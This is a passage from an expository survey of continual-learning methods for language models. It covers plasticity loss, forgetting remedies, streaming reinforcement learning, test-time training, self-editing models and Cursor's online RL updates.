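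These were small networks that classified pictures or controlled simulated robots. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same fault in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the sequence for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million weights after the seventh. The effect was small, though, and differences between the languages often obscured it.

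The starting point of the decline followed a rough law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

P is the number of weights, excluding the vocabulary table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token stretches the model can train on before it starts to decline. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for one billion weights and about 9 trillion for seven billion. The three smallest models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so shuffling doesn't prevent the decline. Growing weights, dormant units and malfunctioning attention heads often accompanied it, but none tracked it in every model, and the researchers have found no reliable diagnosis or cure.

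If the example learner's 32 billion active weights are the right number to enter, the law implies that it could take in about 32 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, which would take 20,000 years at 50 tokens a second. But the number of updates may matter more than the number of tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues updated their models about once per half-million tokens, while the learner updates every 1,000. Counted in updates, it would reach the limit after about 38 years, minus whatever its pre-training had used up. A model with one billion weights would reach it in about two. These estimates extrapolate a hundredfold beyond the largest model tested, but they suggest that forgetting is a greater risk to a very large learner than reaching this limit.

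### Is forgetting curable?

According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton bases his claim that forgetting is "totally curable" on the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments with that algorithm don't test the claim. On ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues scored each network only on the task it had just learned. In a later experiment, they kept old classes in the training data so that forgetting would not affect the result.

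There is a plausible link all the same. An algorithm that knows which parts of a network are useful could protect those parts as well as recycle the rest. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* mentions a method by Elsayed and Mahmood that tackles both faults this way, shielding useful weights from drastic change. The same idea lies behind elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss on new material:

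L = L_new + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the protection.

Ning and colleagues tried this on language models with 8 and 9 billion weights, and no value of λ worked well. With a weak penalty, the models lost about 10 per cent of their score on each task by the end of the sequence. A strong penalty preserved their scores, but they learned new tasks far worse than unprotected models did. Ning and colleagues argue that this is partly because each weight serves many unrelated concepts, so protecting it for one blocks changes needed for another. They did no better than chance at identifying the neurons relevant to a task, but much better at identifying relevant features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal state into more specific parts. Penalizing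 changes to those features worked better than penalizing changes to weights. On one model, it preserved earlier tasks better than any other method they tried, but this version also stored 200 sequences from every earlier task.

Most of the good results on language models use stored examples. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a two-billion-weight model in stages to manage computing resources. On one series of tasks, the model trained without protection against forgetting did no better than a program that copied the label of the most similar training example. With replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier stages into training, the model finished within 0.05 of one trained on all the stages together. The study tested only one model and two orderings, and replay was the only protection it tried.

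Replay is less dependable when the material is broader. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) tested continued pre-training of language models on newer Wikipedia text and code. At larger scale, replaying old examples at random still left the models substantially worse on general benchmarks. A rule that people use to schedule flashcards worked better. It brings back an example sooner if the model is close to forgetting it. The rule recovered between 5 and 37 percentage points of the accuracy on old knowledge that unprotected training had lost, and it preserved the benchmark scores.

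So forgetting in large models can be reduced, mainly by keeping old data and training on it again. Sutton and Javed want a learner that stores no data, and these results neither show that one is possible nor rule it out. Weight protection failed for Ning and colleagues, which fits Javed's view that the proposed remedy won't work on existing models, but Oak Lab hasn't yet shown that it works on new ones.

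### Games and robots without a buffer

Reinforcement learning offers the best evidence that a network can learn from a raw stream. Modern algorithms failed without their stored experience, as *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* showed, but its authors then found a recipe, Stream-X, that replaces the steadying effects of a batch:

- Running averages put every input and reward on a common scale, since a single reward a thousand times larger than usual would otherwise swamp everything else.
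- Layer normalization keeps the values inside the network within a steady range, and most connections start at zero, so that an update for one situation interferes less with others.
- A special optimizer limits how far any weight can move in one step.

The optimizer keeps a slowly fading record v of the largest recent update proposed for each weight, and divides the current proposal u by it:

v ← max(βv, |u|)

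w ← w + αu/v

Since v is always at least as large as the current |u|, one unusual experience cannot move any weight by more than α. In batch training, averaging would have reduced the effect of such an outlier. The optimizer stores two numbers per weight, v and the eligibility trace that Stream-X uses to assign credit, so for the example learner it would take as much memory as Adam.

Stream-X often matched batch methods across 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, using one fixed group of settings for each algorithm. In one test, the floor under a simulated robot switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. The Stream-X robot recovered each time and walked better on later visits to the same floor. SAC, a batch algorithm with a buffer of a million experiences, collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. Old experience from the other floor may have started the collapse,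 but it can't explain why SAC kept performing badly after the buffer had refilled. In another test, Stream-X learned the game Pong from the screen image on a microcontroller and raised its share of wins from 45 to 97 per cent. The microcontroller had 512 kilobytes of memory, while a buffer of a million frames would have needed about a gigabyte.

Learning from a stream takes more experience than batch training. The Atari agents trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play at normal speed. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) call streaming agents "notoriously sample-inefficient" because each experience is used for one update and then discarded. To get more from each experience, they also train the agent to predict its own future internal state. This made learning unstable at first because successive experiences are so alike, and they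 had to remove the part of each gradient that repeated earlier ones. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses instability by choosing the size of each update according to how much it will change the network's output, instead of how far it will move the weights.

For difficult robot tasks, researchers have returned to batch training for the early stage. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* pre-trains its robots in many parallel simulations and uses the stream only to adapt them. Walking on four legs or handling objects takes too long to learn from scratch in a single stream.

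### One continuous video

Carreira and colleagues at Google DeepMind arrived at much the same setup with video. They joined thousands of recordings into long streams and trained models on 24 hours of video, shown in sequence, to predict future frames or label objects. They scored each model on the stream it was learning from, which measures adaptation, and on separate video with learning switched off, which measures generalization.

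The models hardly learned with Adam. Its running average of past gradients gives it momentum, which carries the weights too far in one direction when successive gradients are nearly the same. RMSProp, which has no momentum, did much better. Updating the weights less often, for instance every 2.5 seconds, helped the models generalize but made them adapt more slowly. Models that updated at every step overfit to the objects in the current room, then predicted those objects in other rooms where they were absent.

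The models also needed pre-training on 150,000 shuffled batches of 1,024 clips each. After that, learning from the stream roughly matched standard training on shuffled video, one example at a time. The results below are from one labelling task, where a higher score means closer agreement with the correct labels.

| Method | On the stream itself | On separate video |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, shuffled, 16 examples per update | 0.495 | 0.398 |
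| Standard, shuffled, 1 example per update | 0.376 | 0.302 |
| Continuous stream | 0.463 | 0.312 |
| Dummy that ignores the picture | 0.547 | none |

The comparison makes learning from the stream look better than it is, because the stream learner had better pre-training than the standard one and did even better when its own video was shuffled. The dummy, which just repeated the most common recent labels, had the highest score on the stream. A live learner can therefore seem to adapt well when it is only exploiting repetition, and an operator needs the test on separate material to tell the difference.

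Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, attacked the repetition directly. Their method keeps a running average c of past gradients and removes from the new gradient g everything that points the same way:

u = g − [(g · c)/(c · c)] c

The optimizer then uses only the remainder, u. On shuffled data, g and c have little in common, so the method has almost no effect. During a slow stretch of video, u is small and the weights hardly change.

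They tested it on a single video of nearly two hours, filmed on a walk through Venice. They took a model that already recognized objects well, trained it on the video in order, and then tested its features on ImageNet. Accuracy on this main test was 6.1 per cent with a standard optimizer and 64.5 per cent with the new method. Another test in the same experiment also measured accuracy before the training, and there it fell from 74.4 per cent to 51.8 with the new method. The method prevented most of the collapse, but the model was still worse at recognizing objects than before the training. A model that started from random weights reached only 8.2 per cent on the main test. The method beat the standard optimizer from every starting point, and one weak model ended up slightly better than it began.

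### What replay costs

A learner that replays k old tokens for each new one does 1 + k times as much arithmetic. Carreira and colleagues found the gain from replay disappointing on video. When both versions ran for 11 hours, replay with four examples per update improved the score by only 2 per cent over training on one, and 16 examples did no better than four.

For a large private learner that reads text, though, replay needs little extra computation or storage. Replaying one old token for each new one would raise the example learner's arithmetic from 1 to 2 per cent of a single H100's peak, and the learner already occupies 208 H100s. A year of text at 50 tokens a second and 4 bytes per token takes up about 6 gigabytes. Getting the old data is harder. A company that builds on someone else's open model usually doesn't have the text from which the model learned its general abilities, and privacy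 rules may forbid an operator to keep what its users wrote. Replay also breaks the single-pass rule.

Many replay methods train on old examples in a separate phase, but a learner in constant use has no pause for this. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents a method for replaying old examples while the network processes current input. Only about a tenth of the units in the network's hidden layers are active for any input. Replay changes only the connections that the current input doesn't use, so it hardly disturbs the processing of that input. Units that have just been active also stay inactive in the next round, which frees more connections for replay.

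The network learned to recognize handwritten digits, two classes at a time, with a store of 1,000 old examples. It made 16,885 replay updates, about 34 times as many as the 500 in the best version with an offline phase, but each update used so few examples that it replayed only about twice as many in total. How much time this adds depends on the hardware, because arithmetic grows with the number of examples, while the time spent reading and writing optimizer state grows with the number of updates. The method made roughly one replay update for each batch of new input. For the example learner, that would add 48 milliseconds every 20 seconds, which would easily fit in the time available.

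In return, the network reached 91.6 per cent accuracy, at least as good as the offline version. When each network saw the stream only once, as a live learner would, the offline version fell to 76.9 per cent and the new method led the best conventional replay method by 1.6 points. On small greyscale photographs, the new method trailed two conventional methods by two to three points. A network with two hidden layers is very different from a language model. Most of a language model's units may be active at once, so it is unclear how much room a large model would have for silent reviewing.

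Another way to save is to store fewer but better examples. Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training*, write artificial ones. Their program searches for a handful of short texts whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the real data, by minimizing

D = 1 − cos(g_artificial, g_real)

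When a new block of data arrives, the program compresses it into a few artificial texts, adds them to the existing memory, and compresses the memory back to its old size. Every block therefore takes the same amount of compute. If a company instead retrained every night on all the data it had collected, the 365th night would take 365 times as much compute as the first, and the year would take 183 times as much as training on each day's data once.

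On five collections of reviews and tweets, a model with 1.3 billion weights was 10 percentage points more accurate after training on as few as five artificial texts than after training on the same number of the best real examples. Generating the texts is slow, although discarding the least useful real data beforehand cut the running time by 30 per cent. The program matches gradients at the model's original weights, and only in its last layer, so the texts may become less useful as continuous learning changes those weights. Ordinary text takes up little storage, so the method seems most attractive where an operator lacks the resources to train on many old examples or isn't allowed to keep them.

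### Continuing against starting again

As Dohare and colleagues point out, the usual way to update a model is to discard it and train a new one on old and new data together. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars in computation each time. Continuing from the existing weights avoids retraining the model on what it already knows. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as the more practical choice when compute is limited. In one case it covers, a model adapted to other languages with a mixture of new and original training data outperformed models trained from scratch.

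Suppose a laboratory has trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and gathers another trillion every year. If it retrains from scratch each year, it processes 16 trillion tokens in the first year, 20 trillion in the fifth, and 90 trillion over all five. If it continues from the previous year's weights and replays one old token for each new one, it processes 10 trillion over the same period, a ninefold saving if the continued model turns out as good.

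Dohare and colleagues tested that condition at equal compute, though only on small images. An 18-layer network learned 100 classes, adding five at each stage and training on all the classes so far. They compared it with a network that started from random weights at each stage and made the same 200 passes over the same data. The continued network was better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. With continual backpropagation, it didn't fall behind. A laboratory could thus continue training the same network for a good while before it needed a remedy for lost plasticity or a fresh start.

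These savings come from training in shuffled batches, so they help a regularly updated shared model at least as much as they help a live learner. Updating a model the size of the example learner once a year on 2 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. With H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed and costing $2 an hour, that is about $540,000. Retraining from scratch on 16 trillion tokens would cost about $4.3 million. Keeping one fully private learner in memory for a year costs $3.6 million with standard methods, during which it learns from 1.6 billion tokens of a single user's stream. For the same money, a laboratory could update its shared model more than six times, and each update would include over 600 times as much new text as the private learner sees in the year.

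## Models that update part of themselves while running

A fully private learner is poor value at $3.6 million a year, so a practical system will probably keep most of its weights frozen and update the rest. Researchers have built several such designs, ranging from one in which a learning step changes a few hundred memory slots to one in which the model may rewrite almost any of its weights.

The designs also differ in purpose. Some are meant to add facts or skills that last. Others mainly reduce the compute needed to read a long document, and they discard their weight updates when the document ends.

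### Memory slots and generated adapters

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduce forgetting by changing very little of the model at a time. They replace one of the 22 feed-forward layers in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which works like an address, and a value made of 1,024 numbers. For every token, the layer makes four lookups, finds the 32 best-matching keys in each, and outputs a weighted mix of their values.

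A batch of text uses between a thousand and a million slots. Updating all of them still causes forgetting, because some slots do general work such as helping with grammar. The method therefore borrows a formula that search engines use to find the words most distinctive of a document:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is how often the new text uses slot i, N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pre-training text (1,000 in the experiments), and n(i) is how many of those batches use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 1 per cent of the new text's lookups and appears in 10 of the 1,000 background batches, while another accounts for 3 per cent but appears in 990 batches. The first slot scores about 150 times higher, so it changes and the second probably does not.

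The learning step updates only the highest-scoring slots, 500 for a single fact and 10,000 for a paragraph. Updating 500 slots permanently changes 512,000 numbers, or 0.05 per cent of the memory.

Lin and colleagues trained models on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested them on questions about other subjects. Full fine-tuning cut the score by 89 per cent, LoRA by 71 per cent, and updating only selected memory slots by 11 per cent. The model with updated memory slots learned the new facts at least as well as the others. Updating only memory slots also caused much less forgetting when models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages in sequence. The method worked best with plain SGD, which needs no optimizer state.

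The main extra work is preparing the text. The researchers rewrote each fact in 64 ways to give a learning step a full batch. Doing this for a whole stream of 50 tokens a second would mean generating and learning from 3,200 tokens a second, so a live learner would have to select what is worth keeping.

A bigger doubt is how long the model would retain what it learns after pre-training. The background sample never changes, so the score protects what the model learned in pre-training but not what it learned later. At 500 slots per fact, 1,000 facts could change half the memory, though some slots were probably chosen more than once. Performance on the new facts kept improving during the experiment, but a real job would run much longer.

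A company may not have to train a new model to use the method. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and again finds little forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning taught the model little and severely damaged its reasoning.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the method that generates adapters without learning steps, starts by running the document through a frozen copy of the model. A second network then turns the copy's internal activations into a rank-8 adapter for one matrix in every layer. Earlier training has taught this second network to produce adapters that make the model answer as if the document were in its context window. The adapter lasts as long as the operator keeps it. When there are several documents, the model adds up their contributions:

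z = Wx + Σ B_d A_d x

A_d and B_d are the adapter matrices for document d. The full formula also includes a small adapter shared by all documents, omitted here for simplicity. Every document affects every answer, even if it is irrelevant, whereas attention can give irrelevant text very little weight.

In November 2026, Derehag measured how much adapters for irrelevant documents interfere with the adapter for a relevant one. A small Gemma model scored 0.198 on the overlap measure with adapters for one relevant document and seven irrelevant ones, 0.740 with the relevant adapter alone, and 0.870 when it could read all eight documents as text. Shrinking every adapter raised the score only to 0.301. The model's internal state contained signs of which document was relevant, but they were clearest around layers 6 to 10, after the irrelevant adapters had begun to interfere. Derehag trained several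 small networks to correct the problem, but none did so reliably.

Compiling everything into a single adapter avoids most of the interference, as the test of personal preferences showed. But the operator has to keep the text and recompile it whenever something changes, so the text is still the real memory. The model also still read past conversations as text, so the adapter reduced the memory in its context window by only 14 per cent, from 10,159 tokens to 8,736.

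The adapters did not always make the model faster, either. With one request at a time, Derehag's two models ran at about 80 per cent of their speed with text. With 16 requests in a batch, they ran 1.09 and 1.66 times as fast as with text. This comparison favours the adapters, because the text version reprocessed all its documents for every request instead of reusing a stored KV cache. Derehag's company sells a text-based memory system, so it has an interest in the result, but it was also looking for a way to make that system cheaper.

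### Networks that learn as they read

Titans, the Google design with a small memory network beside a frozen core, changes its memory through small learning steps during use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, train the memory network M to store associations. For each token, two fixed matrices produce a key k and a value v, and M should return the value when it receives the key. The loss measures how far off it is:

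ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

If M already predicts the value well, the gradient is small and little changes. An unexpected input gives a large gradient, which the researchers call surprise. The full update has two parts:

S ← βS − η∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + S

S is a running total of recent surprise. It works like momentum, so text just after a surprising event also affects the memory, even if that text is predictable. The model calculates β, η and α separately for each token, using rules it learned in pre-training. To recall something, it sends a query through M without updating M.

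The value of α controls how fast the model forgets. If α averaged 0.0001 per token, half of an old memory would fade after about 6,900 tokens, or a little over two minutes at 50 tokens a second. For half to survive a year at that speed, α would have to average about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The model can set α close to zero when nothing needs erasing, but learning to do this almost perfectly over a year is much harder than over a single document.

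The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can work with contexts of more than 2 million tokens and beats other models at finding facts hidden in long texts. In use, Titans needs extra compute for a backward pass through the memory network and extra space for S, which is as large as the memory itself.

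*Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation of Titans, tested the design on language, recommendations and time series. The memory recovered some of the information lost when the model split its input into chunks, and the model matched or beat strong alternatives on some tasks. But when the rest of the model was frozen, updating the memory alone did not produce meaningful learning during use. A small memory network may therefore help a model keep track of a document without helping it learn a new skill.

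End-to-end test-time training changes a larger part of the network and uses ordinary next-token prediction instead of a separate memory task. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limit attention to the latest 8,000 tokens and let the weights carry information from earlier text. After each chunk of about 1,000 tokens, the model takes one step on the average loss:

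W ← W − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(W)

Here b is the number of tokens in the chunk. W covers only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. In a model with 760 million weights, 88 million (about 12 per cent) change. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned in pre-training.

This resembles dynamic evaluation, except that pre-training prepares the model for the updates:

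1. The model reads a training text chunk by chunk, predicting each chunk and then taking a learning step on it, just as it will in use.
2. The developer averages the prediction losses over the whole text.
3. A larger training loop changes the starting weights so that this average falls. To do this, it has to calculate how the starting weights affect every later update, which requires gradients of gradients.

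In a toy model without attention, updates while running barely helped unless training had prepared the model for them, in which case it did almost as well as a model with full attention. This supports Javed's argument that a model has to learn how to learn, and may explain why Saka got so little from updating models trained to run without updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that developers could start from an ordinary trained model and add the preparation later, but they have not tested this.

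The researchers' largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the updating model predicted better than one with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times as fast on an H100. Some of its advantage in prediction did not come from learning in use, because it was already ahead during the first 1,000 tokens, before its first update. The researchers think this is because its starting weights need to suit only the present chunk, while a frozen model's weights have to suit everything that might follow.

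The model was very bad at recalling details. It retrieved a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a model with full attention. Its attention window covered about 6 per cent of the text, and at shorter lengths its success rate also roughly matched the share of the text in the window, so it probably found the key only when the key was still there. The updates improved its general predictions but apparently stored almost none of the pass-keys.

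Learning from each chunk increases the arithmetic of a forward pass by at most about half, because the backward pass covers only a quarter of the blocks. Pre-training is a bigger problem because it took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length on which developers usually spend most of their compute. Storing each user's changes would also take a lot of memory: if 12 per cent of the example learner's weights were private, they would take up about 240 GB per user in 16-bit form, roughly the memory of three H100s. Operators could also no longer share those weights across a batch.

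In both Titans and end-to-end training, the changing weights all follow one schedule. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, argue that a model should learn at several speeds. They point out that an ordinary language model has only two extremes in use: attention responds to every token, and the feed-forward layers never change. Their design, Hope, fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks, each of which updates after a different number of tokens:

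Wⱼ ← Wⱼ − η Σ ∇ℓ, once every Cⱼ tokens

The sum covers the tokens since block j last changed. If three blocks had chunks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, a stream of 50 tokens a second would update them every 20 seconds, about every 3 minutes and about every half hour. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose old information, while the slow ones keep it longer and can help the fast ones recover it. Hope also replaces Titans' fixed rules for writing to memory with rules that adapt during use.

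A translation experiment tested whether updating parts of a model at different speeds reduces forgetting. The model received material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written text, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of its ability in one language when material on the other arrived. Adding blocks that update at different speeds restored most of that ability, and a version with three speeds came close to the results of learning each language alone. Several other tests used an existing Llama 3 model, with such blocks added and another 15 billion tokens of training, so developers may be able to adapt existing models instead of training new ones from scratch.

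This test is more relevant to learning a job than a pass-key search is, because the model has to keep using something it learned earlier, though two languages are still a short sequence. Slow blocks don't save much arithmetic, because the model has to calculate a gradient for every token even if it applies the total only once every half hour.

### Models that choose their own changes

The designs so far use fixed rules to decide what to change. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, in which the model writes the material for its own fine-tuning. Given a passage, it produces a "self-edit", usually a set of statements to train on and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. An ordinary training program then applies the edit.

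Reinforcement learning mainly teaches the model to write better edits, which serve as its training material. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a compact version of this process for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. The model writes several edits, the program trains it on them and tests the results, and those results then guide further training.

Fine-tuning on its own material raised SEAL's accuracy from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent on questions about passages it could no longer see. This material worked better than text written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. The result suggests that learning from a stream is difficult partly because of how the information is presented. Lin and colleagues rephrased their facts for a related reason. But SEAL takes a lot of compute to train, since judging each edit requires a small fine-tuning run and a test. Better training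 material also doesn't stop later updates from overwriting what the model learned.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues removed the training program as well. They gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights access to a copy of its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a Python workspace that blocked gradients and optimizers. The model could write code to change almost any weight outside the input and output layers. It could also run itself up to 20 times to examine its internal states or compare the edited and original versions on the same problems.

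One tool weakens what a weight matrix W writes along a chosen direction u in the model's internal state:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

In one session, the model found that its finished answers were usually right, but many answers ran until they hit the length limit. It averaged its internal states over 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and used the difference between the two averages as a direction to edit. It tried several edits to late layers, which made performance worse. It then removed 5 per cent of that direction from two matrices in layer 8, and accuracy on unseen problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

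The researchers then had the software test each finished edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8 per cent on 490 unseen problems with eight answers each. It added 0.5 to a setting in every linear-attention layer that affects how quickly the layer's running state fades. Fewer answers then reached the length limit. In one example, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

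The edit therefore made the model better at finishing its answers, and there is little evidence that it learned any new mathematics. A fault that makes a model repeat itself may have a simple cause in the weights, but raising one setting probably can't add knowledge of a company's accounts.

The accuracy gains over the eight sessions did not build on one another. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one. The model compared its edits with the original version, so a later edit could have been worse than the one it replaced. The three submitted edits happened to improve in order, but Fan and colleagues' description of accuracy as only rising makes the process sound more cumulative than it was.

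A repair test had similar limits. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the model, which cut the share of problems it solved from 58.5 per cent to zero. The undamaged model examined the copy, identified the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, which brought accuracy back to 33.0 per cent. The fault was easy to see once the model inspected that matrix, because its largest value was 1,397 times the median. But the model also made unnecessary changes to 19 other matrices, and changing only the faulty one would have restored accuracy to 55.0 per cent.

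Still, the sessions needed little compute. They used only forward passes, and the ones that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single chip. The smaller models in the family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, while those with 4 and 9 billion weights broke themselves by adding random noise. Larger models may do better, but the study tested none above 27 billion weights.

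The closest earlier work had a much stronger model do the editing. In a blog post of 2 November, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra had fixed a fault in a small language model by changing the small model's weights. This fault also involved endless repetition. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and that the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

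In an article written by its automated newsroom, The Rio Times found no independent replication of the self-editing result by 26 November. The paper had not been peer-reviewed either. Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every self-edited model before use.

### How close they come to the strict definition

As tested, none of the designs clearly meets every condition of the strict definition, which counts weights that reset after each session as temporary state.

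| Design | Changes weights during use | Takes the stream once, in order | Keeps building on earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Could, but tested as separate training | Yes, with rephrased copies | Yes |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Yes, through generated adapters | Yes, for each document | Poorly, because adapters interfere |
| Titans | Yes | Yes | Only until the reset |
| End-to-end test-time training | Yes | Yes | Only until the reset |
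| Hope | Yes | Yes | Intended, but tested on short sequences |
| SEAL | No, in separate rounds | No | Yes, in how it writes lessons |
| Direct weight editing | No, in separate sessions | No | No, each session starts again |

Of the designs that keep what they learn, sparse memory fine-tuning comes closest to continuous online learning. An operator would still have to run it alongside the model's normal work and show that the memory could keep accepting new material. Hope is closest in intent, because Behrouz and colleagues want to end the separation between training and use.

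All seven designs still start with a model that has had a long pre-training phase. End-to-end test-time training makes that phase slower, because the model has to learn how to learn before anyone uses it. Relying on pre-training departs from the Alberta Plan, which allows no special training periods, but it may be a sensible compromise. A company could pay once for general knowledge and a good way of learning, then let a small part of the model adapt to each job.

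The experiments also used much smaller models than the ones companies sell. The largest was the self-editing model, which had 27 billion weights, about a fortieth as many as the example learner. The largest model in the original Titans experiments had 760 million weights, and the largest in the end-to-end experiments had 3 billion.

Removing the reset would be an obvious next test for Titans and end-to-end training, but it could make them worse. In Rannen-Triki and colleagues' experiment with 100 books, resetting worked better than learning continuously. Tandon and colleagues cite the opposite result for a robot that learned from video of its own workstation and improved much more without the reset. A person's job is probably more like the workstation than a series of unrelated books. However, the longest texts in the end-to-end experiments had 128,000 tokens, which a stream of 50 tokens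 a second would supply in about 43 minutes.

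## Learning from all users into one shared model

A robot that adapts to its own workstation develops weights that suit no other robot, and private weights are expensive to serve. An operator can avoid this expense through pooled learning, in which every copy of the model runs the same weights and sends records of its work to a central trainer. The trainer then produces a new version, which replaces the old one everywhere.

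When all users share one model, batching works as well as it does for a frozen model, and users also split the cost of training. At $2 per chip-hour, the example learner costs $3.64 million a year, or $3.64 per user if it has a million users. Its 208 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could learn from about 7.7 billion tokens every five hours.

However, a lesson takes hours to reach the weights, and a single firm's quirks are still too rare in the data to affect them much.

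The method also applies outside language models. In 2021, Lyft deployed a system that learns from the results of matching drivers with riders, and Behdin and colleagues report that it brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a similar method for robots, where each round of experience from the fleet updates one general model that then goes back to the robots. For language models, the best-documented example is Cursor.

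### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the guess, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. The model runs at every keystroke or cursor movement and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains the model on what users accept and reject.

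Part of the job is knowing when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. A model that maximizes this reward will show nothing below the threshold, without a separate program to filter its guesses. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the length of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

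The training uses a policy gradient, which makes an action more likely if it earned a reward and less likely if it earned a penalty:

∇J = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

J is the average reward, s the state of the code, a the model's action, R the reward and π(a | s) the model's probability of choosing that action in that state. The average E has to cover actions chosen by the current model. Once the weights change, the old records no longer represent the current model's choices, so Cursor has to release the new version and see how people respond to it. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model handles 25 to 33 million requests.

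The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw a fifth fewer. The main improvement was therefore in withholding unwanted suggestions, which is useful to programmers but far short of learning a job.

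### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's larger model, which carries out whole programming tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argued that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer, so they also train on real sessions. Each cycle has four steps:

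1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards. This covers billions of tokens.
2. The trainer calculates how the weights should change and updates them.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

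The whole cycle takes about five hours. Sending out a new version usually takes less than a minute, as Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explain in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The full model takes up about a terabyte, but a training step changes only some of the stored weights, so sending just the differences can cut the transfer to about a twentieth of the size. A server stops for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights.

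Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without giving the number of users or a margin of error. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May, includes no newer results from live training. It attributes that model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

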